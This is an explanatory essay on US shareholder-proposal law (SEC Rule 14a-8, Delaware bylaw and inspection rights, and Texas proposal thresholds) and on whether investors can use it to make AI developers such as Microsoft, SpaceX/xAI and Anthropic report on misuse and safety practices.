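# Whether shareholder proposals can force AI developers to disclose safety and misuse practices

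## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder proposal is a short resolution that a shareholder of a US listed company puts to a vote of all shareholders at the annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote beforehand by proxy, authorising someone else, usually a company official, to cast their votes as they instruct. They learn what is up for a vote from the proxy statement, which the company sends out some weeks before the meeting, so a proposal missing from it has very little chance of passing. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, therefore requires companies to include qualifying proposals in the proxy statement.

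The rule dates from 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC reasoned that a company misled its shareholders if it asked for their proxies while leaving out a proposal it knew was coming. For the first few decades, most proposals concerned matters like executive pay and the choice of auditor. Activists began using the rule for social questions in the late 1960s, and shareholders now use it to ask technology companies what data they train AI on, who uses it, and what they do when a customer misuses it.

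### Filing a request

In one example of the procedure, 59 shareholders who together held more than $80 million of Microsoft stock filed a proposal on 1 July 2025 about misuse of the company's AI and cloud services, according to the campaign document *Risky Business* (2025). The text is in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, under the title *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The filers asked the board to publish a report, "at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information", on how well Microsoft's human rights due diligence (its checks for harm that its business may do to people) prevents, identifies and addresses customer misuse that violates human rights or the laws of war. In support, they cited reports that Israel had used Microsoft's technology in attacks on Palestinians, and Microsoft's admission that it cannot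 see how customers use its software on their own servers.

The SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the official text of Rule 14a-8, sets three alternative ownership thresholds. A proponent must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to meet a threshold, so the $80 million did not affect eligibility, and one person who had held $2,000 of stock for three years could have submitted the same request. A long list of co-filers does show the board and other investors that the request has backing.

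The remaining conditions are mostly paperwork, though a proponent who slips on one can lose the proposal:

- The proposal and its supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words. Words inside an image count too, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *SEC Staff Legal Bulletin 14M Rescinds Prior Staff Guidance* points out.
- It must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.
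- The proponent must prove ownership, usually with a letter from a broker or bank, and promise to keep the shares until the meeting.
- The proponent must offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after filing.
- Nobody may submit more than one proposal per meeting.

A company that finds a fixable defect in a proposal has 14 days to notify the proponent, who then has 14 days to correct it. The word limit shapes a proposal's content more than any other condition. The Microsoft filers had to fit the request, the evidence and the case for investors into about a page, which left little room to define what a good report would contain.

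### Print, negotiate or exclude

A company that receives a valid proposal can include it in its proxy statement, persuade the proponent to withdraw it, or try to exclude it. Microsoft included the misuse request.

Negotiation is common and hard to see from outside. The Congressional Research Service notes that a withdrawal often signals a settlement, in which the proponent drops the proposal in return for a promise from the company. Proponents withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, a record year. No regulator oversees these deals, no central register lists them, and many stay private, so any count of what proposals have achieved will be incomplete. One deal that became public also involved Microsoft, which agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The newsletter writer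 Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes this as a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that had filed a proposal on the subject.

Jenner & Block advised companies in 2025 that rules making it easier to exclude proposals could serve as "leverage in negotiations" over withdrawal. A proponent who expects a proposal to be excluded anyway may withdraw it in return for a modest promise.

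To exclude a proposal, a company must file an exclusion notice with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its definitive proxy statement, give its reasons, and send the proponent a copy. Microsoft's proxy statement was dated 21 October 2025, so the last day for a notice was 2 August, about a month after the misuse request came in. The burden of proof lies with the company. Besides the procedural defects above, the rule recognises 13 grounds:

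1. Improper subject: state law does not allow shareholders to act on the matter.
2. Violation of law: the company would break a law by carrying out the proposal.
3. Violation of proxy rules: for instance, the text contains materially false or misleading statements.
4. Personal grievance: the proponent is pursuing a private claim or benefit that other shareholders do not share.
5. Relevance: the operations concerned fall below 5% of the company's assets, earnings and sales, and have no other significant link to its business.
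6. Absence of power: the company has no power to do what the proponent wants.
7. Ordinary business: the proposal deals with day-to-day management.
8. Director elections: the proposal would remove a director, question a nominee's competence or otherwise affect the election.
9. Conflict: the proposal directly conflicts with one that the company itself is putting to the same meeting.
10. Substantial implementation: the company has already met the proposal's aim.
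11. Duplication: another proponent has already submitted substantially the same proposal for the same meeting.
12. Resubmission: a recent proposal on the subject won too few votes (under 5% if shareholders have voted on it once, 15% if twice, 25% if three or more times).
13. Dividends: the proposal concerns a specific amount of dividends.

### What a no-action letter was

Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal almost always asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter as well. This was an informal reply in which the staff said whether they would recommend enforcement against the company if it omitted the proposal. The practice developed informally after the SEC began requiring companies, in 1947, to file their reasons for an exclusion, and companies started asking whether they would face enforcement. The staff usually replied that there appeared to be "some basis" for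 exclusion, that they were "unable to concur", or that they expressed no view.

The SEC staff wrote in *Informal Procedures Regarding Shareholder Proposals* (2019) that their replies "do not and cannot adjudicate the merits" and that only a court can decide whether a company may exclude a proposal. A company could omit a proposal without a staff letter, and the proponent could sue whether or not the staff had issued one. In October 2025 a shareholder complained that Microsoft had left two other proposals out of its proxy statement while the staff were still reviewing them, and Microsoft (2025) responded in a supplementary filing.

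According to the Congressional Research Service, most companies and proponents accepted the staff's informal letter as final. One reason is that the letter came from the people who would have had to start an enforcement case. The SEC (1980) had told the public that it could rely on such letters as the views of the staff's division, though not as official views of the Commission. The letters also accumulated into something like case law, and the rule directs companies to cite earlier ones where possible. A proponent who disagreed with the staff had to ask a federal court for an order before the company sent out its proxy materials, which is a lot of work for a vote on a non-binding request.

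The law firm Morrison Foerster's *A Season of Change* counts more than 360 requests in the 2025 season, up from around 270 the year before, and reports that the staff sided with the company about 69% of the time. The staff stopped answering requests altogether on 14 August 2026, under the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), although companies must still file the 80-day notice. A month later the Commission proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026).

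### The opposing statement and the vote

A board that prints a proposal can also print a statement opposing it. The board must show the proponent this statement at least 30 days before filing the definitive proxy statement, so that the proponent can object to anything materially false. The rule sets no word limit for the board's statement.

Microsoft's board recommended a vote against the misuse request, as did some investors. ADL (2025) reports that JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, saw the proposal as part of the campaign to boycott Israel and welcomed its defeat. GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services had backed the proposal. Institutional Shareholder Services is a proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting recommendations to the funds that own most large companies, so its support can sway many shareholder votes.

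Proponents campaign too, partly through notices that they file with the SEC. Filing these notices has become harder for small shareholders. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* quotes the staff's January 2026 announcement that they would object to notices filed voluntarily by anyone holding no more than $5 million of the company's stock. Most notices had been voluntary. A coalition's combined holdings matter for this threshold, although they don't count when its members submit a proposal.

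On 5 December 2025, Microsoft shareholders cast 1.34 billion votes for the misuse report and 3.74 billion against, or 26.34% in favour (Microsoft, 2025). The proposal needed a majority of votes cast, excluding abstentions, so it failed. But its support exceeded every resubmission threshold, including the 25% that applies from the third vote onwards, so the filers could submit it again.

Shareholders filed the proposal again. The new text, published by the religious investors' centre IPJC (2026), makes essentially the same request but supports it with a sharper argument, that The Guardian, not Microsoft's own checks, discovered that an Israeli military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the lead filer is the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic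 sisters, which together with 55 co-filers holds more than $300 million of stock. Microsoft printed the proposal again, and the vote is due on 8 December 2026.

### Three meanings of "force"

Whether shareholders "forced" anything at Microsoft depends on what the word means, and people who argue about shareholder proposals often slide between three meanings.

"Force" can mean making a company print a proposal. Rule 14a-8 gives even a small shareholder a legal right to this, unless a ground for exclusion applies.

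A company may have to print a shareholder's request for a report, but that does not oblige it to publish the report. The Microsoft filers, for example, only made a request. Such proposals are advisory, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that they make up about 98% of those submitted in a typical year.

"Force" can also mean pressuring a company into disclosing or changing something when it has no legal duty to. There is a hint of this in the Microsoft case. On 5 November 2025, a month before the vote, Microsoft told its employees about a new channel for reporting concerns over how its technology is used, and said it was strengthening its human rights review before signing certain contracts. It filed the message with the SEC because it covered the same subject as the shareholders' proposal. But in the message Microsoft attributed these steps to a news story about surveillance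 in Gaza and the West Bank, and it is hard to say how much the coming vote contributed. The new channel is also not the report that the filers had asked for.

Evidence for one of these meanings does not carry over to the others, so each gets its own test below.

### Who files AI proposals

Religious investors have been prominent in proposals about misuse. The sisters lead the Microsoft filing, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) includes the request in its list of resolutions. These investors tend to ask about human rights, surveillance and military customers.

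Union funds have long used the rule, and by 1994 they had overtaken public pension funds as the most frequent institutional proponents. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted, and shareholders voted on the proposal in 2024. Responsible-investment firms, which manage money for clients with social or environmental aims, also file proposals. One of them, Arjuna Capital, has asked several large developers to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation.

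Conservative groups use the same procedure, often with different concerns. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* describes a typical request, which asked the company to report on how it oversees the risk that its AI is biased against religious or political views. It won 0.69% of the vote at the 2025 meeting. Some requests are harder to place politically. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* describes a request for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data to develop and train AI, which won 13.36%.

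Four of the six shareholder proposals on Microsoft's 2025 ballot concerned AI, including one about its use in oil and gas production. None was for a report on how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The proposal on misuse came closest, and its filers raised the issue out of concern for human rights.

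## Advisory requests and binding bylaws: what a passed proposal obliges a board to do

Even a majority vote for the misuse report would not have obliged Microsoft's board to write one, because state corporate law limits what shareholders may order a board to do. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, but more than two-thirds of S&P 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to SEC Chair Paul Atkins in *Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal* (2025). The dispute over what shareholders can compel is therefore mostly about Delaware's statute and its courts.

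### Why proposals ask

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages the company's business. *Stockholder Proposals* (Fisch, Haan and colleagues, 2025) explains that shareholders may not pass a resolution that requires directors to act, except on the few matters that the statute gives to shareholders, such as amending the bylaws. Those matters do not include deciding what to publish about AI misuse.

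In 1976 the SEC told companies that a proposal dictating to the board might unlawfully intrude on the board's discretion, while one that recommended or requested something would not. Under a note to Rule 14a-8(i)(1), the "improper subject" ground for exclusion, SEC staff now assume that a recommendation is proper under state law "unless the company demonstrates otherwise". A proponent who writes "the board shall publish a report" may therefore have the proposal excluded before a vote. To avoid this, nearly all proponents submit requests, which lawyers call precatory proposals, such as "shareholders request that the board publish a report".

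Passing an advisory proposal has small legal consequences. The resolution becomes a formal act of the shareholders, the company must record it in its minutes, and a listed company must report the vote count to the SEC. The board has no legal duty to do what the proposal asks, but it may feel pressure to act because the same shareholders elect the directors. Boards often do part of what a proposal asks.

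No board has yet lost a vote on a request about AI misuse, so how one would respond remains hypothetical. Gerber and Gim (2026), in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*, counted 29 proposals that had won a majority by early July 2026. Of these, 28 concerned corporate governance and one concerned executive pay. No environmental or social proposal passed.

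### The power to write bylaws

Shareholders who want to give the board an order have to use the bylaws, the company's internal rules on matters like how it calls meetings and how many directors make a quorum. Section 109(b) of the Delaware statute broadly allows bylaws to relate to "the business of the corporation, the conduct of its affairs", and the powers of its directors, as long as they are not inconsistent with law (quoted in Walther, 2015, *Bylaw Governance*). Under section 109(a), a company's charter may also give directors the power to amend the bylaws, but shareholders keep that power too.

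Read alone, section 109(b) would seem to let shareholders adopt a bylaw against selling AI to armies. Section 141(a) suggests they can't, because it gives the board authority to manage the business, which clearly includes choosing customers. The text doesn't settle which provision takes priority. A bylaw must be consistent with law, including section 141(a), but the board's authority under section 141(a) is subject to exceptions elsewhere in the statute, which might include section 109(b).

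The main attempt to get around this constraint led to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *CA Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008). In March 2008 the pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, used Rule 14a-8 to propose a bylaw at CA, a software company, on contested board elections, in which shareholders run their own candidates against the company's. According to Posner's *Delaware Supreme Court answers questions posed by SEC*, the bylaw would have required CA to reimburse the reasonable expenses of shareholders who ran candidates for fewer than half the seats, provided that at least one candidate won.

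CA wanted to leave the proposal out. Its Delaware lawyers gave the SEC an opinion that the bylaw was unlawful, and AFSCME's lawyers gave an opinion that it was lawful. The SEC's staff had no good way to choose between them. Delaware had amended its constitution the year before to let the SEC put questions directly to the state's highest court. The Commission did so on 27 June, and the court answered 20 days later.

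The court first had to decide whether AFSCME's bylaw was a proper subject for shareholder action. It held that under section 141(a), shareholders may adopt bylaws that set the procedure by which a board makes decisions, but not bylaws that make particular business decisions in the board's place. AFSCME's bylaw looked substantive as worded, because it ordered the company to spend money. But the court relied on the bylaw's purpose, which was to make it easier for shareholders to nominate directors. Because shareholders have a recognised interest in how elections work, the court found the bylaw procedural and a proper subject.

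The SEC had also asked whether the bylaw would cause CA to violate Delaware law, and AFSCME lost on that question. Directors have fiduciary duties to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The bylaw would have made them pay even when those duties called for refusing, for instance because someone had run a campaign for petty personal reasons. Blank Rome's *Delaware Supreme Court Answers SEC's Cert. Request in CA v. AFSCME* quotes the court's objection that the text did not "reserve to directors their full power" to decide against reimbursement in a specific case.

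So CA could not exclude the proposal as an improper subject but could exclude it as a violation of law. The following year, Delaware's legislature authorised bylaws on election expenses, which dealt with AFSCME's particular problem. The general test survives but is not very clear. Walther reports that Justice Jacobs, who wrote the opinion, later said the court might have written it better if it had had more than two weeks.

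### Testing a bylaw on AI misuse

Suppose shareholders of a Delaware AI developer propose this bylaw: "Each year the board shall publish a report on how the company tests its AI models for misuse, what uses it forbids, and how it responded to violations."

The bylaw's supporters would start with the breadth of section 109(b). The bylaw would set no safety standard and would leave the company free to build any model and sell it to anyone. A developer with terrible practices could comply by describing them accurately. Supporters could also argue that the word "shall" can't by itself invalidate a bylaw, since the court in *CA* accepted a bylaw as procedural even though it ordered a payment. And they could connect the report to elections, as AFSCME did, by arguing that shareholders choose the directors who oversee the company's AI and can't judge that oversight without information about it.

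That last argument seems to me to be the best one available, but it stretches *CA* a long way.

Almost any fact about a company might help someone judge its directors. If that were enough to make a bylaw procedural, shareholders could order reports on pricing or product plans, and the court's limit would restrict very little.

Opponents would say that whether to publish is a business decision. A report on misuse testing could help competitors or show attackers which safeguards are weak, and weighing such risks is the board's job. They could also cite a 2013 case in which Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, upheld a Chevron bylaw on where shareholders may bring certain lawsuits. Ising, Mueller and colleagues note in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that the court treated the bylaw as procedural because it regulated where shareholders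 could sue, not whether they could. The AI bylaw, by contrast, settles whether the company publishes at all.

Even Walther, a scholar who favours strong bylaws, argues that shareholders cannot mandate action, though they may prohibit specific actions if the board keeps enough other ways of carrying out its policies. This argument gives little support to a bylaw ordering a board to publish a report, because such a bylaw would mandate action.

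The bylaw as drafted also repeats AFSCME's mistake of having no exception for cases where publishing would breach the directors' duties. The exception could be a single clause, such as "unless the board determines that publication would be inconsistent with its fiduciary duties". This would improve the bylaw's chances in court but weaken it in practice, because a board that didn't want to publish could invoke the exception. The board would still have to make a decision and be ready to defend it, which an advisory proposal does not require.

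Another option is a bylaw requiring managers to give the board an unpublished misuse report every year. This looks much more like procedure, since it governs what directors see before they decide. Bylaws commonly require a treasurer to report to the board on the company's finances. But while the board would be better informed, the bylaw would not produce any public disclosure.

No Delaware court has decided whether shareholders can require a report of either kind. According to Ising and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that often represents companies in these disputes, the *CA* and Chevron decisions are the only Delaware guidance on which bylaws count as procedural. Based on that limited guidance, a bylaw requiring the public report would probably fail without the exception and has an uncertain chance with it. A proponent would also need to get the bylaw onto the ballot over the objection of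 a company with a legal opinion that it is improper or unlawful. If it passed, a board that can also amend the bylaws might try to repeal it.

### Atkins's case against advisory proposals

The SEC has generally assumed that shareholder proposals worded as requests are proper under state law, so companies could not usually exclude them as improper. In October 2025 SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argued that this assumption might not hold, at least in Delaware. If he is right, companies incorporated there could exclude almost every shareholder proposal, including every request for a report on AI.

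Atkins began with the text of Rule 14a-8(i)(1), which lets a company exclude a proposal that is "not a proper subject" for shareholder action under the law of its home state. State law therefore decides which subjects are proper, and the SEC can't give shareholders a right to make proposals if the state withholds it. Critics mostly accept this but disagree about what Delaware law provides.

On that point Atkins relied on Kyle Pinder, a partner at a Delaware law firm. Pinder summarises the argument in *Reframing Precatory Stockholder Proposals Under Delaware Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Delaware's statute does not mention advisory proposals. Pinder reads the cases as giving shareholders the right to vote on the election of directors, matters that the law or the company's own documents reserve for them, and matters that the board chooses to put to them. A request that a shareholder forces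 onto the ballot fits none of these categories, so Pinder concludes that shareholders have no inherent right to make one.

Atkins also quoted Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, who told an SEC roundtable in 2007 that Delaware does not have "imaginary voting". But when asked why companies never made this argument, Strine answered that the SEC had made up advisory proposals and that Delaware was "fine with it". Atkins acknowledged in a footnote that Frank Balotti, an expert on Delaware law, told the same roundtable that the statute does authorise advisory proposals, because shareholders may properly ask directors to do things.

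Fisch and colleagues side with Balotti, arguing that shareholders hold powers incidental to those in the statute. For example, Delaware's statute doesn't expressly let shareholders nominate directors, but Delaware courts recognise that they can, since the right to elect directors would mean little otherwise. Advisory votes can be necessary in the same way. Only a board can start amending a company's charter, so shareholders who want an amendment have to ask the board for it, and they can ask as a body only by passing a request.

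The cited court decisions help but don't settle whether a Delaware company must hold a vote on an advisory resolution. In the closest Delaware case, from 1987, Chevron refused to give a conservative group its list of shareholders, partly because the group wanted to promote a resolution that would not bind the board. The Court of Chancery rejected that objection, reasoning that influencing the board was a legitimate aim. But the dispute was over access to the list, not over whether Chevron had to hold a vote. New York's highest court approved an advisory resolution more directly in 1954, but it was applying New York law.

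In *Rule 14a-8 Permits Precatory Proposals* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), University of Minnesota law professor Brett McDonnell disputes a different step. He agrees with Pinder that Delaware guarantees no right to make advisory proposals, but argues that Delaware doesn't forbid them either, and that what the law permits is a "proper subject" for shareholders. On this view, Atkins could be wrong about the rule even if Pinder is right about Delaware law.

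This is the strongest reply because it doesn't depend on how a Delaware court would rule on incidental powers. It also fits how the SEC has used the rule. Pinder writes that any ability to submit advisory proposals in Delaware comes from Rule 14a-8 itself. If "proper" meant "guaranteed by state law", the rule would have applied to almost nothing in Delaware for decades. Atkins could answer that the SEC misread state law all that time, but McDonnell's reading explains the SEC's practice without assuming that error.

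The SEC's note creates only a presumption that a recommendation is proper, and Atkins is right that a company may rebut it. He said that a company "should prevail" if its documents do not grant shareholders the right to make such recommendations and it obtains a supporting opinion from a lawyer, and he expressed "high confidence" that the staff would agree. Yet in the *CA* case, the SEC received two conflicting legal opinions and asked the Delaware Supreme Court which was correct. It is hard to see why one opinion should be enough on a question that divides Delaware specialists. McDonnell adds that the SEC could rewrite the rule after public notice and comment, but can't reverse its meaning through staff letters.

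### An argument that no company used

The SEC's staff stopped answering most exclusion requests in November 2025 but kept answering those based on Rule 14a-8(i)(1). Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reports that the staff cited recent developments and a lack of guidance on how state law applies to advisory proposals. Any Delaware company could have taken up Atkins's invitation.

Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) found no company that sought to exclude a proposal on this basis. Companies excluded about 165 proposals that season, by Gerber and Gim's count, on more familiar grounds.

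The improper-subject ground had rarely succeeded. DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025) counts about 38 requests that used it over ten years, of which SEC staff granted four. McDonnell suggests that companies may also have held off using it because a presidential order in December 2025 directed the SEC to consider changing the rule. The first company to act would also have risked losing a test case in court, which would have helped every proponent in Delaware.

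The staff no longer answer any requests, so a company that cites this ground would have to defend it without a staff letter. Delaware's legislature has not addressed the question. Its 2026 amendments made three targeted changes to other parts of the statute, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The question would matter far more if the SEC carried out its plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave proposals to the states.

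### Inspecting the books

Delaware shareholders have one right that can compel a company to hand over information without a shareholder vote. Under section 220 of the statute, any shareholder, however small their stake, may demand to inspect the company's books and records. The demand must be in writing and under oath, and must state a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. If the company refuses, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order it to comply. The 1987 dispute over Chevron's shareholder list was such a case.

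The purpose requirement rules out a general wish to know how safe a company's AI is. Shareholders most often say they want to investigate wrongdoing or mismanagement, which requires a "credible basis", meaning some evidence that it may have occurred. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let pension funds inspect a drug distributor's records about its possible role in the opioid crisis. The funds cited government investigations and lawsuits as evidence. An investor in an AI developer might meet this standard with evidence that managers knew of illegal misuse and ignored it.

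Moral objections alone are a weaker basis for demanding company records. In *State ex rel. Pillsbury v. Honeywell* (1971), an opponent of the Vietnam War had bought Honeywell shares to challenge its production of fragmentation bombs, and demanded its records on weapons. Minnesota's Supreme Court denied the demand because it found that his concern was political and unrelated to the value of his investment. The decision doesn't bind Delaware's courts, but a proponent who cares mainly about military uses of AI would do well to show a financial interest too.

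Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025, which Atkins described as part of an effort to stop companies leaving the state. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The statute also limits "books and records" mainly to a list of formal documents, including board minutes, materials given to the board, and recent annual financial statements. A court can order more only in limited circumstances. For an AI developer, the list would cover a presentation to directors about misuse, but generally not raw test results, incident logs or emails between engineers, unless someone had given them to the board.

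The records shareholders obtain usually stay private. The company may set reasonable restrictions on how shareholders use and distribute them, since they can contain trade secrets, legal advice or details of security weaknesses. Some of the contents may become public later in a lawsuit, often in redacted form. The bylaw requiring managers to report to the board on misuse each year would at least create a document that a shareholder with a proper purpose could demand to read, but showing it to other shareholders would normally require the company's consent or a court's permission.

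## Which AI developers shareholder proposals can reach

Shareholders can demand records from any Delaware company, listed or private, but Rule 14a-8 applies only to companies subject to the SEC's proxy rules. Those are mostly US companies with voting shares on an American exchange. An unlisted US company can also be subject to the rules if it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders of record. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count toward the 2,000, so a large start-up can remain exempt.

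Shareholder proposals can't reach most foreign developers either. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are private. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, but the SEC exempts "foreign private issuers" like Alibaba from the proxy rules. A foreign company loses this exemption only if US residents hold most of its voting stock and its management, assets or business are largely American.

| Developer | Can shareholders use Rule 14a-8? | Who controls the votes |
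| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody |
| Amazon | Yes | Nobody |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Its founders, with 52.9% |
| Meta | Yes | Its founder, with 60.8% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Unclear, because of a Texas statute | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Yes, once they have held shares long enough | Seven co-founders, though a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | No, it is private | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |

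### The newcomers

Anthropic filed publicly for a listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

Few of Anthropic's new shareholders can file a proposal yet. Even large holders must have owned their stock for a year, so a person who bought on the first day has to wait until 19 November 2027. Most of them can realistically aim for the 2028 annual meeting at the earliest, and the SEC may have rescinded the rule by then. People who held voting shares before the listing might qualify sooner.

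OpenAI was still private in mid-November 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published in June, predicted that OpenAI would have made its own IPO filing public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. A listing would let shareholders file proposals, but it wouldn't by itself give them much influence over the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

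Shareholder proposals can reach private developers indirectly, through their listed investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft's shareholders could ask how the company weighs the risks of that investment. But they couldn't use a proposal to get OpenAI's test results. Microsoft could answer that it has no power to publish another company's records, and lack of power is one of the 13 grounds for excluding a proposal.

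### The Texas thresholds

SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so SpaceX shareholders now own a leading AI company. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and has opted in to a 2025 state statute that lets certain listed companies set much stricter requirements for shareholder proposals. To use the statute, a company must have its main office in Texas or a listing on a Texas exchange, and must write the requirements into its governing documents.

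Under the statute, a proponent must:

- hold voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the total;
- have held them for at least six months before the meeting, and keep them until it ends;
- solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

The hurdles don't apply to director nominations. At a company of SpaceX's size, $1 million is far less than 3%, so the dollar figure is the effective minimum. It is 500 times the lowest federal threshold of $2,000, although the Texas holding period is shorter than any federal one.

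The $1 million test would exclude most individuals but not an organised campaign. The 56 filers of the current Microsoft proposal together own more than $300 million of stock, so at least one must own more than $5 million.

The solicitation requirement is probably worse for them. Under the federal rule, the company prints the proposal and sends it to all shareholders at its own expense. Under the Texas statute, a proponent must also solicit other shareholders, which can mean preparing separate proxy materials and paying lawyers to check them. Founder control makes this requirement easier to meet. If one person holds 60% of the votes, the proponent can reach the required 67% by soliciting that person and the holders of another 7%, but the founder would probably vote no, which makes the expense hard to justify.

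### Can Texas override the SEC?

A shareholder who has held $2,000 of SpaceX stock for three years qualifies under Rule 14a-8 to propose a report on the misuse of Grok, but Texas law lets SpaceX require $1 million in stock. No court appears to have ruled on the conflict, so it is still unclear which law prevails.

SpaceX's case would rest on state law, which normally determines what business shareholders can bring to a meeting. Parts of Rule 14a-8 also depend on state law, including its "proper subject" test and its requirement that anyone presenting a proposal on the proponent's behalf be qualified to do so. SpaceX could argue that the federal rule gives shareholders access to the company's proxy statement only for business they could have raised at the meeting anyway.

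It could also cite *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), in which a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The court held that Congress had given the SEC power over disclosure and the procedure for soliciting proxies, but had left the distribution of voting power to the states.

The nun's lawyers could reply that the "proper subject" test concerns what a proposal is about, and Texas has not made AI misuse an improper subject, since a shareholder with $1 million could submit the same text. Texas has changed who may submit it, and Rule 14a-8 already sets its own ownership test for that. If a state law conflicts with a valid federal rule, the federal rule prevails.

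They could also cite *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947) as precedent. Transamerica had refused to put a shareholder's proposals to a vote, relying partly on a bylaw that required certain changes to be announced in advance in a document that management wrote. The appeals court ordered the company to include the proposals, because otherwise management could use the bylaw to defeat the purpose of the federal proxy rules. Unlike that bylaw, the Texas hurdles were authorised by a legislature, but SpaceX still chose to adopt them.

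The shareholder seems to have the better argument that SpaceX must print the proposal, at least while Rule 14a-8 remains in force. The outcome at the meeting is less clear. A court might hold that SpaceX must print the proposal but that Texas law lets the chair refuse to put it to a vote. That would be awkward, since proposals are printed so that shareholders can vote on them.

SpaceX may not need to win this argument, because it could leave the proposal out of its proxy statement and wait to see whether anyone sues. Few shareholders with $2,000 of stock would. Rescinding the federal rule would remove the conflict but leave the Texas hurdles in place.

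### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

At Meta and Alphabet, a proposal that reaches the ballot is hard to pass because the founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. Alphabet also has a third class with no votes, and someone who owns only those shares can't submit a proposal.

Shares with extra votes let a founder sell most of a company and still control it. Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta. A founder with ten votes per share could control that many with only about 13% of the stock if everyone else had one vote per share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet. A proposal that these founders oppose cannot pass, even if every other shareholder supports it.

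The founders' control doesn't give Meta or Alphabet an extra ground for excluding a proposal, so both have to print a valid one on the same terms as Microsoft. But their boards have less reason to fear the vote, because the founders can re-elect every director themselves.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic separates control of shareholder votes from control of the board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share. A company set up by the co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share, which it uses to elect most of the directors. Class E gives employees a vote on limited matters. Class N, which normally has no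 votes, is mainly for business partners, including Amazon and Google.

At Anthropic, a request for a misuse report would be a general matter, so the founders could defeat it alone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

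Independent shareholders don't hold all of the remaining 49.9% of the votes, because each of the seven co-founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders would then own about a tenth of all shares and at least a tenth of Class A, leaving independent shareholders with at most about 45% of the votes.

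A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can therefore control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, so a proposal with majority support among Class A holders would pass. This is the most plausible way for a proposal that some founders oppose to win. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

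The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Public shareholders therefore cannot remove any director without the support of the founders or the trustees, which weakens the usual pressure behind an advisory proposal. The trust's share carries no vote on ordinary proposals.

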